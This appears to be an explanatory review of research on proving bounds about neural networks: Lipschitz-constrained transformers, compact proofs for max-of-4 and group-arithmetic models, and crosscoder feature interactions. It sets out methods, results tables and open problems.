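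Newhouse and colleagues also limit the norm of the weight matrices after every training step. One method, spectral normalization, scales a matrix down until its norm is at the allowed maximum. Another, spectral soft cap, applies a polynomial that shrinks the matrix's largest stretching factors and barely changes the small ones. It works with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum norm. Newhouse and colleagues use that maximum to prove that the cap can always undo any growth from an update. There is no such guarantee with AdamW, a more common optimizer.

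The main results were:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, constrained | 15.2 | 45% |
| Small image classifier, ordinary | 7,619 | 45% |
| 2-million-parameter transformer, Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145-million-parameter transformer, weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| The same, weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| The same, weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
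| Ordinary transformer of similar size | none | 39.4% |

The Shakespeare model predicts single characters and the larger ones predict tokens of internet text, so their accuracies aren't comparable. At small scale, the constraint seems to do little harm to performance. The Shakespeare model had a lower loss than a larger published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be well tuned. At 145 million parameters, a bound of 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half. The model that matched the ordinary transformer needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

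The exponent is this large because the bound for an attention block contains the square of the limit on activation size. When weight norms can exceed 1, that limit grows by some factor at every block, so later blocks have far larger constants than earlier ones. Multiplying these constants gives an exponent that grows roughly with the square of the depth, whereas if all layers had equal constants it would grow only in proportion to the depth.

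The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues take this to suggest that their model operates far from the worst case, but evidence from a sample can't replace the bound. They leave tighter bounding methods, such as LipSDP, to future work.

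Even the bound of 10 allows large changes in individual logits, because it measures vectors by their root-mean-square size, a kind of average over coordinates. Suppose an explanation's error in the token embeddings has a root-mean-square size of 0.01. The bound then limits the root-mean-square change in the logits to 0.1. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, a single logit could still change by 22 if the others stayed the same, which is more than enough to change the model's answer.

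## Proofs of accuracy for a small transformer that finds the largest number

Lipschitz bounds use a network's weights but no knowledge of what the network has learned to do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether such knowledge reduces the computation a proof needs. They worked out how small transformers find the largest of four numbers, and used that explanation to prove lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy.

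### The task and the explanation

Each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the right answer is the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. The transformer has a single attention layer with one head, and no MLP or layer normalization. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the models answer correctly on 99.92% of all lists. Because the models are small enough to run on every list, researchers can compare any proved limit with the true accuracy.

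With only one layer, the output splits exactly into a few terms. Let tᵢ be the number at position i, let q be the last number in the list, and let j be a possible answer. The model's logit for j is

D(q, j) + Σ αᵢ[V(tᵢ, j) + W(i, j)]

where the sum runs over the four positions and the attention weights αᵢ are proportional to

exp[A(q, tᵢ) + B(q, i)]

Each capital letter stands for a table of numbers that one can compute by multiplying the model's weight matrices. The tables belong to three paths:

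- The query-key path (A and B) sets how much attention each position gets. A depends on the number there and B on the position itself.
- The output-value path (V and W) sets how the attended numbers and positions change the logits.
- The direct path (D) carries the last number to the output without going through attention.

In the trained models, A hardly depends on q and rises by about 1.24 whenever tᵢ rises by 1. The model therefore gives a 40 about 3.4 times as much attention as a 39. V mostly copies: except for numbers below about 7, attending to a number raises that number's own logit the most. The explanation is that the model attends to the largest number and copies it.

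The unexplained part consists of B, W and D, which are all small, and the ways A and V depart from the simple pattern. Setting B to zero raises the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. The hard lists are those with other numbers close to the largest. In (39, 39, 39, 40), for example, the three 39s together get almost half of the attention.

### A general argument and a computation

Each proof consists of a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. Researchers make the argument once, then run the program on a particular model to get a guaranteed lower bound on that model's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

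The simplest useful program runs the model on every list and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but needs about 2⁴⁷ operations. A program that always returns 0 needs essentially no computation, but its bound is vacuous. Gross describes a baseline between the two in Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Running the model on a fraction of the lists can prove an accuracy of up to that fraction, so half of the lists can prove up to 50%. An explanation helps only if it leads to a proof with a better bound than this baseline for the same amount of computation.

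The measure includes only the computation needed to check a proof. It excludes the work of finding the proof, including the time researchers spend studying the model and any search for constants that the program uses.

### Setting the unexplained part to its worst values

Setting B to zero tests only one replacement, but a proof has to cover every value the unexplained part could take. Gross and colleagues therefore use pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained part with the most harmful values permitted. If the model still gives the right answer with these values, it must also do so with the real ones.

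Suppose the largest number in a list is m. The model is right if every wrong answer j has a lower logit than m. The proof therefore needs an upper bound below zero on the logit of j minus the logit of m, for every j.

The term W is the easiest to bound. It contributes a weighted average over the four positions, which can't exceed the largest entry. The program uses the largest value of W(i, j) − W(i, m), as if all the attention went to the worst position. No real list produces this attention pattern, but W is so small that the overestimate loosens the bound only slightly.

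The same shortcut fails for V. If the proof assumed that all the attention went to the most harmful number, none would go to m, and the proof would guarantee only that accuracy is at least 0%. The proof has to use the fact that m attracts more attention than the other numbers.

Gross and colleagues show that some lists are never the worst case. For example, leaving positions aside, the logit difference for the list (5, 9, 40, 20) always lies between the differences for (5, 5, 40, 20) and (9, 9, 40, 20). If the model correctly answers 40 for the last two lists, it must also do so for the first. The program therefore only needs to check lists made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number.

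For B, it tries the largest number in the positions that attract the least attention and in those that attract the most, and keeps the worse result. For D, it uses the most harmful wrong answer, even if a different wrong answer is the most harmful for V.

The program can then count whole groups of lists at once. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 20, and the other two positions hold numbers smaller than 40. There are 40 such numbers and 3 possible places for the 40, which makes 3 × 40² = 4,800 lists. If 38 of the smaller numbers pass the check, the program counts 3 × 38² = 4,332 lists as ones the model certainly gets right. Each case involves three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64). Gross and colleagues therefore call this proof cubic.

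The sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they rely more on the explanation. The model attends more to larger numbers, so numbers far below the largest get little attention and their exact effects matter less. For each combination of largest and last number, the program uses a minimum gap, usually between 1 and 5, and counts the model as wrong on any list where a smaller number is within that gap of the largest. It then treats all the remaining numbers alike, assuming that each gets as much attention as the one that attracts the most, and that each affects the logits as badly as the most harmful one.

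If 30 attracts the most attention and 3 does the most harm, the program uses a hypothetical number that does both. This is still a valid worst case, but it is worse than any real list. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, about 6.9% of lists fall within the gaps and count as wrong from the start. Finding the gaps by the obvious method takes longer than the brute-force proof, although they expect it would be easy to speed up.

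### Cost and guaranteed accuracy

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, of which 100 are sub-cubic. The main results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
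| Low-rank query-key path | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic query-key path | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic query-key and direct paths | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With the same number of operations, the baseline, running the model on part of the data, would guarantee an accuracy of well under 0.1%. The improvement comes mostly from knowing how the network's parts fit together.

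The cubic proof still leaves about 790,000 lists without a guarantee, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. Proving that a model never does something would require checking those 790,000 lists some other way. Gross told Filan that the method adapts easily to such claims because it already bounds the worst case within each group of inputs. He added that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

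The proofs in the last four rows of the table replace exact calculations for the query-key path, the direct path or both with approximations that take less computation. But Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound V without multiplying out its matrices, so every sub-cubic proof still includes that step. Accepting a bound of 0.283 instead of 0.702 therefore saves almost no computation overall. These variants are informative mainly because they show how the bound changes without the exact calculations.

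The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%, over about 10³⁶ possible lists. The sub-cubic proof guaranteed 56.1%.

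### The mean+diff trick

One simple change to the sub-cubic proof raises its guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation. The change addresses a problem that arises whenever a proof takes the worst case of two terms separately.

Suppose y is either 0 or 1, and a proof needs a lower limit on f + g, where

f = −10y

g = 10y ± 0.1

The terms in y cancel, so the true minimum of f + g is −0.1. Minimizing f alone gives −10, at y = 1, and minimizing g alone gives −0.1, at y = 0. Adding these gives −10.1, which is a valid lower limit but about a hundred times too pessimistic, because it sets y to 1 in f and to 0 in g.

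The trick is to move the average of g from one term to the other. For a given y, the average of g over its two signs is 10y, so one can write

f + g = (f + 10y) + (g − 10y)

The first bracket is always 0, and the second is never below −0.1. Minimizing them separately now gives −0.1, which is the exact minimum. The rearrangement works with any function of y in place of 10y, but a poor choice can make the limit worse.

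In the sub-cubic proof, the wrong answer j corresponds to y. D(q, j) depends mostly on j and only slightly on the last number q. Gross and colleagues average D(q, j) over q, combine this average with the other terms for each j, and take the worst case over j. They bound the small differences from the average separately. Without the trick, the program can use one wrong answer for the direct path and another for attention, even though the model gives only one answer per input.

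Both versions of the proof leave out the same terms. The bound improves because the proof accounts for something those terms have in common, so even a little information about how terms combine can matter a great deal.

### How much a proof leaves unexplained

To measure how much understanding each proof uses, Gross and colleagues define its unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of free values still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used by the proof is correct.

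The brute-force proof treats the model as a black box that outputs 64 logits for each of 64⁴ lists, so it leaves 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values unexplained. The cubic proof uses the split into paths, so it leaves only the entries of the five tables unexplained. A, V and D have 4,096 entries each, and B and W have 256 each, for a total of 12,800, or about 2¹⁴.

Shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which fits the idea that understanding makes proofs shorter. But the correlation is rough, and the measure hardly distinguishes the sub-cubic proofs, which all have about 2¹² or 2¹³ unexplained dimensions. It also ignores the magnitude of the values it counts. A table of negligible entries adds as many unexplained dimensions as a table with the same number of entries that determines the answer, so the measure doesn't bound how much the unexplained part could change the output.

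### Small errors that combine badly

The most important negative result concerns A, the part of the query-key path that the explanation describes best. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each formed from one column and one row, with a singular value that measures its size. For A, the first singular value is about 620 times the second on average, so what remains after the first rank-one matrix is tiny. That first matrix is nearly the same whichever number comes last, and it rises steadily with the attended number, as the explanation predicts.

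But A is the product of four matrices, divided by √32, and multiplying them out takes time that a shorter proof is supposed to save. Gross and colleagues therefore split off the largest components of each matrix. They can compute the products involving these components quickly and exactly. The proof then needs to bound the product of the four leftover matrices without calculating it.

The relevant size is the largest difference between two entries in the same row, because this limits how far the error could shift attention from one number to another. Before the division by √32, the scores for consecutive numbers differ by about 1.24 × √32, or 7. For the model that they studied most closely, the methods gave these limits:

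| How the error is calculated or bounded | Largest difference in a row | Divided by 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four leftovers (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them, then bound the last product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Operator norm of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four operator norms | 43 | 6 |
| Bound every product in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

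The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is quick to compute and never smaller than the operator norm.

The table rows with values of 5.67 and 97 use the same inequality. In a product of matrices P and R, two entries in the same row differ by at most the sum of the absolute entries in that row of P, each multiplied by the largest difference between entries in the matching row of R. Taking absolute values ignores any cancellation between positive and negative terms. Applying the inequality once makes the limit about three times the true error, and applying it at every multiplication makes it more than fifty times as large as the true error.

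With an error limit of 97, the proof can show that the largest number gets more attention than another number only if the gap between them is at least about 14. Only about 40% of lists have such a gap. With the same treatment of the direct path, raising the limit from 5.67 to 97 reduced this model's guaranteed accuracy from 0.635 to 0.293.

The Frobenius limit of 2,732 is even worse. Scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so a proof using this limit couldn't show that the model attends more to 63 than to 0. Gross and colleagues report that approximating each factor separately and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way gives only a trivial bound.

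The leftovers look like noise, which mostly cancels when summed. If 32 terms are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 5.7 in size, but it could be as large as 32. Each multiplication of the leftovers sums over 32 coordinates, so a worst-case bound can overestimate the error by a similar factor each time. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors". They speculate that there may often be no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, in which case the only way to prove that they don't is to do the full calculation.

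The errors did have some structure, however. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest difference in a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. An estimate that treated the leftovers as pure noise would have been much closer than any of the bounds that take little compute, but about 30% too low.

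All this happens within one layer, in a product of four matrices with no nonlinear function between them. In *Compact Proofs*, the slides for a talk, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) list the growth of errors with the number of layers as a further open problem. They suggest dealing with the noise by fine-tuning, sampling or heuristic arguments, which replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case.

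Gross told Filan that fine-tuning might suppress noise that does nothing, but that some noise comes from parts of the network that do important work elsewhere. He compared this to random vectors in many dimensions. Proving that a particular set of them is nearly perpendicular generally requires checking every pair, unless someone chose the vectors systematically. He suggested rearranging networks so that what works on average works systematically, and said he hadn't yet met a fundamental obstacle. A proof about a network altered in this way would not cover the original.

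### Whether better explanations give better bounds

If errors in the explanation make a proof's bound loose, more accurate explanations should give tighter bounds for proofs that take the same amount of computation to check. Gross and colleagues tested this by comparing models. Describing A by its first component alone is more accurate when the ratio of its first singular value to its second is higher. Among proofs that use this description, models with higher ratios tended to have tighter bounds.

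The relationship was clearest for a strategy that limits the error by its operator norm. Its line of best fit was

guaranteed accuracy / true accuracy = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with R² = 0.41, so the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between models. The effect is small. The ratio has a standard deviation of about 130, which corresponds to a difference of less than 0.03 in the bound. For longer lists or a larger vocabulary, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

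Some of this relationship also follows from the strategy itself, because the operator norm of what remains after removing the first component is close to the second singular value. A smaller second singular value therefore leads almost directly to a tighter bound. The result supports grading an explanation by how tight a proof is, but it isn't strong independent evidence that more faithful explanations lead to better proofs in general.

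Across all the strategies together, however, proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A shorter proof has to simplify the model more, and unless the simplification is perfect, the bound gets looser. A loose bound from a short proof therefore doesn't show that its explanation is worse than the one behind a longer proof. Bounds are a fair way to compare explanations only when the proofs are similar in length.

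### Limits of the method so far

The general arguments are written on paper, though Gross says a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof, could check them. The arguments apply to exact real numbers, while the programs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to handle this difference but leave that work for later.

Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the models. They had first explained the models with ordinary interpretability methods, on a task with a known answer. Whether the approach works for larger models depends largely on whether researchers can explain those models accurately enough, which Gross and colleagues regard as an open question. Max-of-4 models also have no MLPs, which make up much of an ordinary transformer. They planned to next study models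 with an MLP that perform modular addition.

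## Proofs for networks that do modular and group arithmetic

MLPs are harder to cover in a proof than attention paths because each neuron's contribution depends on whether the neuron is on. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in one-layer transformers that do modular addition. The input is two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 58, and the right answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. For example, 40 and 30 give 11. The main model in the paper answers all 3,481 possible inputs correctly.

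These models give every token the same fixed attention, so the 512 neurons of the MLP do all the nonlinear work. Apart from some small terms, the logit for an answer c is

Σ wᵢ(c) × ReLU[uᵢ(a) + uᵢ(b)]

where the sum runs over the neurons. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, each neuron's effect splits into two halves. The x/2 half adds a contribution from a to a contribution from b, so it contains no interaction between them. All of the interaction is in the |x|/2 half.

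The model needs the interaction between a and b. If its logits were only sums of separate effects of a and b, the right answer's logit, averaged over all inputs, would equal the average logit of all the answers. The model therefore couldn't give the right answer the highest logit every time. The interaction is the computation itself, so an explanation has to include its total over all the neurons.

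### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The network represents each number n as a point on a circle, at the angle kn. The frequency k is a multiple of 2π/59, and the main model uses four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59). Averaging the points for a and b gives a point whose direction depends on a + b and whose distance from the centre is |cos(k(a − b)/2)|.

Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. Leaving out the distance factor, neuron i contributes roughly

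ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the logit for c, multiplied by a weight. The phase φᵢ differs from neuron to neuron. Yip and colleagues found that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and that the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore close to integrating over all phases, and that integral has a simple exact value:

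∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as a rectangle under the curve, with its weight as the width and its response as the height. What remains to bound is the difference between the rectangles and the true area.

For example, when a + b and c are both 0, the integral is 2/3. With eight neurons at phases spaced π/4 apart, only the neuron at phase 0 contributes, because at every other phase one of the two factors is zero. The sum is 1 × π/4, or 0.785, which is 0.119 too high.

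Because the curve's slope never exceeds 2, the error can be bounded without knowing a, b or c. A rectangle of width w, centred on its phase, is off by at most w²/2, so with N evenly spaced neurons the total error is at most 2π²/N.

| Neurons | Sum of rectangles | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.571 | 0.904 | 4.93 |
| 8 | 0.785 | 0.119 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 0.027 | 1.23 |
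| 128 | 0.667 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

The last row uses the trained model's average number of neurons per frequency. The limit is true but very loose, because a rectangle that is too high on one side of its phase is usually too low on the other, and the limit ignores this cancellation.

### The bound for trained networks

The same calculation works with the phases and weights of a real network. It takes one pass over the neurons and covers every a, b and c at once, whereas brute force runs the whole MLP on every input. Yip and colleagues applied it to the |x| half and added an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases. Relative to the average size of the integral, the errors were:

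| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues call them non-vacuous because they are below 1, a low standard that requires only that the integral predict the neurons' total better than a guess of zero would. When they applied the method to the whole ReLU function instead of the |x| half, the limit for frequency 12 was vacuous because, at 0.55, it exceeded the integral's average size of 0.42.

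They also trained 150 more models. Of the 151, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron. They checked one case for each frequency in each of these 100 models. The actual errors were small in 82% of the cases, and the median limit for those cases was 47% of the integral's average size.

None of this yet guarantees that a model gives the right answer. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that the bound omits the MLP's bias and some smaller paths. It also covers only each neuron's main frequency. This matters when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre and the main frequency hardly distinguishes the right answer from the others.

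The model compensates with a weaker second frequency, usually twice the main one, that acts through the x/2 half. This raises the right answer's logit where the main contribution is weak. A formula for the logits that includes the distance factor, as the integral explanation requires, has an R² of 0.86. Dropping the factor raises R² to 0.98, so the second frequency largely cancels the factor's effect.

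A later paper on the same task, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), studies idealized ReLU networks built from cosine and square waves with random phases. It proves that their accuracy almost surely becomes perfect as the number of neurons goes to infinity. This confirms that the idealized algorithm works, but because the result is about infinite width, it doesn't bound the error of a trained network with 512 neurons.

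### Three explanations of one kind of network

Addition modulo 59 is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements in which every step can be undone. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied another, whose elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given any of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements x and y, the network has to output the single rearrangement xy that has the same effect as x and y combined. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

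Researchers had already published two explanations of such networks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the proposed mechanisms inconsistent with each other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) uses the fact that matrices can represent rearrangements, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. According to this explanation, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest logit to the rearrangement that matches the product. The explanation doesn't cover how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

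Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed a process of elimination instead. In their account, each neuron's input from x is constant on blocks of rearrangements called cosets, and so is its input from y. The two inputs cancel when xy belongs to a certain set, such as all rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3. When xy is outside the set, the neuron favours the answers outside it, and enough such neurons leave only one answer. But the account doesn't determine how strongly a neuron responds when xy is outside its set. If the response were close to zero for many pairs, the network would get those pairs wrong.

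Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The matrices in these networks permute a small set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set. In the most common case, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which are permuted in the same way as the five objects. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. Applying x or y only reorders the pairs, which doesn't change the sum over them. The logit for an answer z therefore depends only on how z differs from xy, and the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest by the same amount on every input.

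The networks also contain a simpler circuit that shows why it helps to know how neurons combine. Every rearrangement has a sign, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. If x has sign s and y has sign t, then xy has sign st. Two neurons and a constant compute this product exactly:

1 − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = st

Each neuron outputs either 0 or 2, and the neurons are never on together, so the total is always −1 or 1. A proof that took the worst case for each neuron separately would show only that the total is at least −3. The ρ-set circuit allows the same kind of exact sum for many more neurons.

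### Turning each explanation into a verifier

As in the proofs for finding the largest number, the verifier is a program that returns a valid lower bound on accuracy for any weights. It also takes a description that assigns each neuron to a place in the explanation. A wrong description can weaken the bound but can't make it invalid, so Wu and colleagues could generate several descriptions for each network and keep the one that gave the best bound. The running times don't include this search.

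The verifier for the ρ-set explanation works in four steps:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs the ideal network on one input to find the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one. By symmetry, the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs.
3. For each pair, it limits how much the differences between the real and ideal weights could reduce that margin.
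4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

The third step uses norms, so it still gives a worst-case bound. However, the bound applies only to what the explanation leaves out, and that error passes through a single layer of ReLU neurons. The explanation has already accounted exactly for the large interactions. The third step still goes through every pair, but it computes only the hidden neurons' activations and skips the 120 logits, which take most of the computation in brute force.

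| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | not reported separately |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The average of 50.4% is misleading because most networks get a bound close to either 100% or 0%. The bound is at least 95% for 45 of the networks. In the 45 networks that do not fit the explanation, some of the pairs of vectors are missing, or a quantity that should be the same for all neurons in a circuit varies between them. These networks are just as accurate as the rest when measured by brute force, so a bound of 0% indicates a gap in the explanation rather than a fault in the network. Wu and colleagues say they discovered these gaps by trying and failing to get good bounds.

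### What a bound says about rival explanations

The coset verifier's lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. The verifier must assume the least favourable values for everything the coset explanation leaves open, and its bound on the resulting error exceeded the margin. The explanation also omits the output bias, which is large in practice. Wu and colleagues trained networks without an output bias to make the test fairer, but the bounds were still vacuous.

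This doesn't show that the coset explanation is false. Every neuron that fits the ρ-set explanation also has the coset pattern, and Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's inputs fit the ρ-set description exactly when they satisfy the conditions from both earlier explanations. They also caution that some assumptions in their coset verifier may have been needlessly pessimistic. Although a tight bound is strong evidence that an explanation is nearly complete, a vacuous bound may only mean that nobody has found a good way to turn the explanation into a proof.

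Experiments on the networks had been even less decisive. Stander and colleagues supported their coset explanation by altering networks and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on networks that add modulo 53, which can't use cosets because 53 is prime, so the group has no suitable subgroups. The effects were in the same direction. For example, swapping the two input embeddings reduced accuracy from 99.55% to 3.85%, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. These tests are therefore weak evidence that a network uses cosets, since networks that work differently also pass them.

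### Reliance on symmetry

The ρ-set explanation fits fewer of the networks trained on other groups. It failed to fit 48% of networks trained on rearrangements of four objects, and 78% of those trained on the 60 even rearrangements of five. Wu and colleagues also tried to adapt their accuracy proof to bound the loss, but the resulting bounds were too weak to be meaningful.

Both studies use tasks with a complete mathematical description and few enough inputs to run them all. This makes the proofs easy to check, but also unnecessary for finding out whether the networks work. The networks have one nonlinear layer, so the proofs avoid the growth of errors over many layers. The proofs save computation by using regularities that mathematicians already understood, such as the value of an integral or the symmetry of a group.

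Filan raised this concern with Gross, a co-author of both studies, noting that group multiplication is the study of symmetry and that language doesn't seem nearly as symmetric. Gross replied that the useful property is more general than symmetry: a network ignores some differences between inputs and treats the remaining cases alike, as a language model might do with synonyms. He expects any network that generalizes to have such regularities, but for language models this was a hope rather than a result.

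Gross was more definite about the error calculations. He had wondered whether the methods for bounding the difference between a real and an ideal network worked only for networks that find the largest number, but the same methods worked in both later studies. Finding the ideal network still took researchers a lot of work. Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools before it can be of any practical use.

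## Counting the cross terms between dictionary features

Researchers wrote the proofs for finding the largest number and for group arithmetic by hand, one kind of network at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to replace this manual work with a general method. A crosscoder can learn its features from any network, so a general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would apply to every network that has one. The method is still incomplete and gives no useful bound for a whole model, but it does give an explicit formula for the error that arises when several features act on the same neuron.

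### One set of features for every layer

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads the activations of many layers, computes a single list of feature strengths z₁, z₂, …, and uses that list to reconstruct every layer:

bₗ = z₁v₁ₗ + z₂v₂ₗ + …

Here vᵢₗ is the direction of feature i at layer l. A feature has the same strength at every layer, but its direction can change. Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions drifted substantially in an 18-layer model, even across layers where the feature stayed strong.

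A proof can use the shared strengths to move from layer to layer. If one list of strengths describes both layer 4 and layer 5, the proof only has to check how closely the network's computation turns the layer 4 description into the layer 5 description. Training doesn't guarantee a close match, because the crosscoder learns only to reproduce the activations at each layer.

This type of crosscoder computes strengths from all the layers, so the network has to run first. The proof takes the strengths as given and checks that they reconstruct the network's input closely. As in the earlier proofs, the computation used to find the strengths doesn't count, and choosing them badly only loosens the bound. The proof needs a list of strengths for each input, so it bounds the loss only on a fixed dataset.

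### Three sources of error

In the layerwise recursion, the error after layer l is at most Kₗeₗ₋₁ + dₗ, where dₗ limits the new error at that layer. The crosscoder proof splits the new error in two. For each feature i, it introduces a function pᵢ(zᵢ) that predicts what this feature contributes to layer l, whatever the other features are doing. Then

eₗ ≤ Kₗeₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(bₗ₋₁) − Σ pᵢ(zᵢ)‖ + ‖Σ pᵢ(zᵢ) − bₗ‖

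The terms on the right are, in order:

- the inherited error, which comes from earlier layers
- the interaction error, which is the difference between what the layer does to all the features together and the sum of the single-feature predictions
- the single-feature error, which is the difference between those predictions and the crosscoder's description of the layer.

Bounding the single-feature error takes little compute. Each pᵢ depends on one number, so a program can compute each feature's error at a range of strengths in advance and look up the values it needs for each input. The same approach fails for the interaction error because there are too many possible combinations of active features. A crosscoder with 1,536 features, 20 of them active, has about 10⁴⁵.

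### A bound for one neuron

The matrices in an MLP are linear, so features interact only at its neurons. For each neuron, the proof finds the dominant feature, the one whose contribution to the neuron's input is largest in absolute value. It predicts the neuron's output from that feature alone and treats the other contributions as error.

Let a be the dominant feature's input plus the neuron's bias, and let b be the sum of all the other inputs. The slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so adding b can't change the output by more than the size of b:

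|ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a)| ≤ |b|

For example, a neuron with no bias might have a dominant input of 3 and other inputs of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2. The prediction from the dominant feature is 3 and the actual output is 3.3, so the true change is 0.3. The other inputs also add up to 0.3, so the two sides of the inequality are equal here.

But b depends on which features are active together. To get a limit made up of separate contributions, the proof counts each feature on its own:

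|b| ≤ 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1

This bound is nearly four times the true change because it ignores the cancellation between −0.4 and the two positive inputs. It is even looser when the neuron is off. If the dominant input is −3, the total is −2.7 and the output stays at 0, but the bound is still 1.1.

### From the bound to a measure of interaction

To find out how much this error could matter to the rest of the network, the paper multiplies each term by the size of the neuron's output weights. Let cⱼₖ be the input that feature j gives neuron k, let wₖ be the list of that neuron's output weights, and let N be a scale set by the average size of the residual stream. If feature i is dominant at the neuron, the interaction between i and j is

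Iₖ(i, j) = |cⱼₖ| × ‖wₖ‖ / N

The formula uses the strength of feature j but not that of feature i, which matters only because it is dominant. The measure is therefore an upper limit on the size of the interaction. For two inputs to a ReLU neuron without a bias, the true interaction is zero if the inputs have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, its size equals that of the input with the smaller magnitude. With ‖wₖ‖ / N set to 1, the inputs 3 and 0.5 give 3.5 together and 3 + 0.5 separately, so they don't interact, but their measure is 0.5. The inputs 3 and −0.4 give 2.6 together and 3 + 0 separately, so their interaction is −0.4, and the measure equals its exact size, 0.4.

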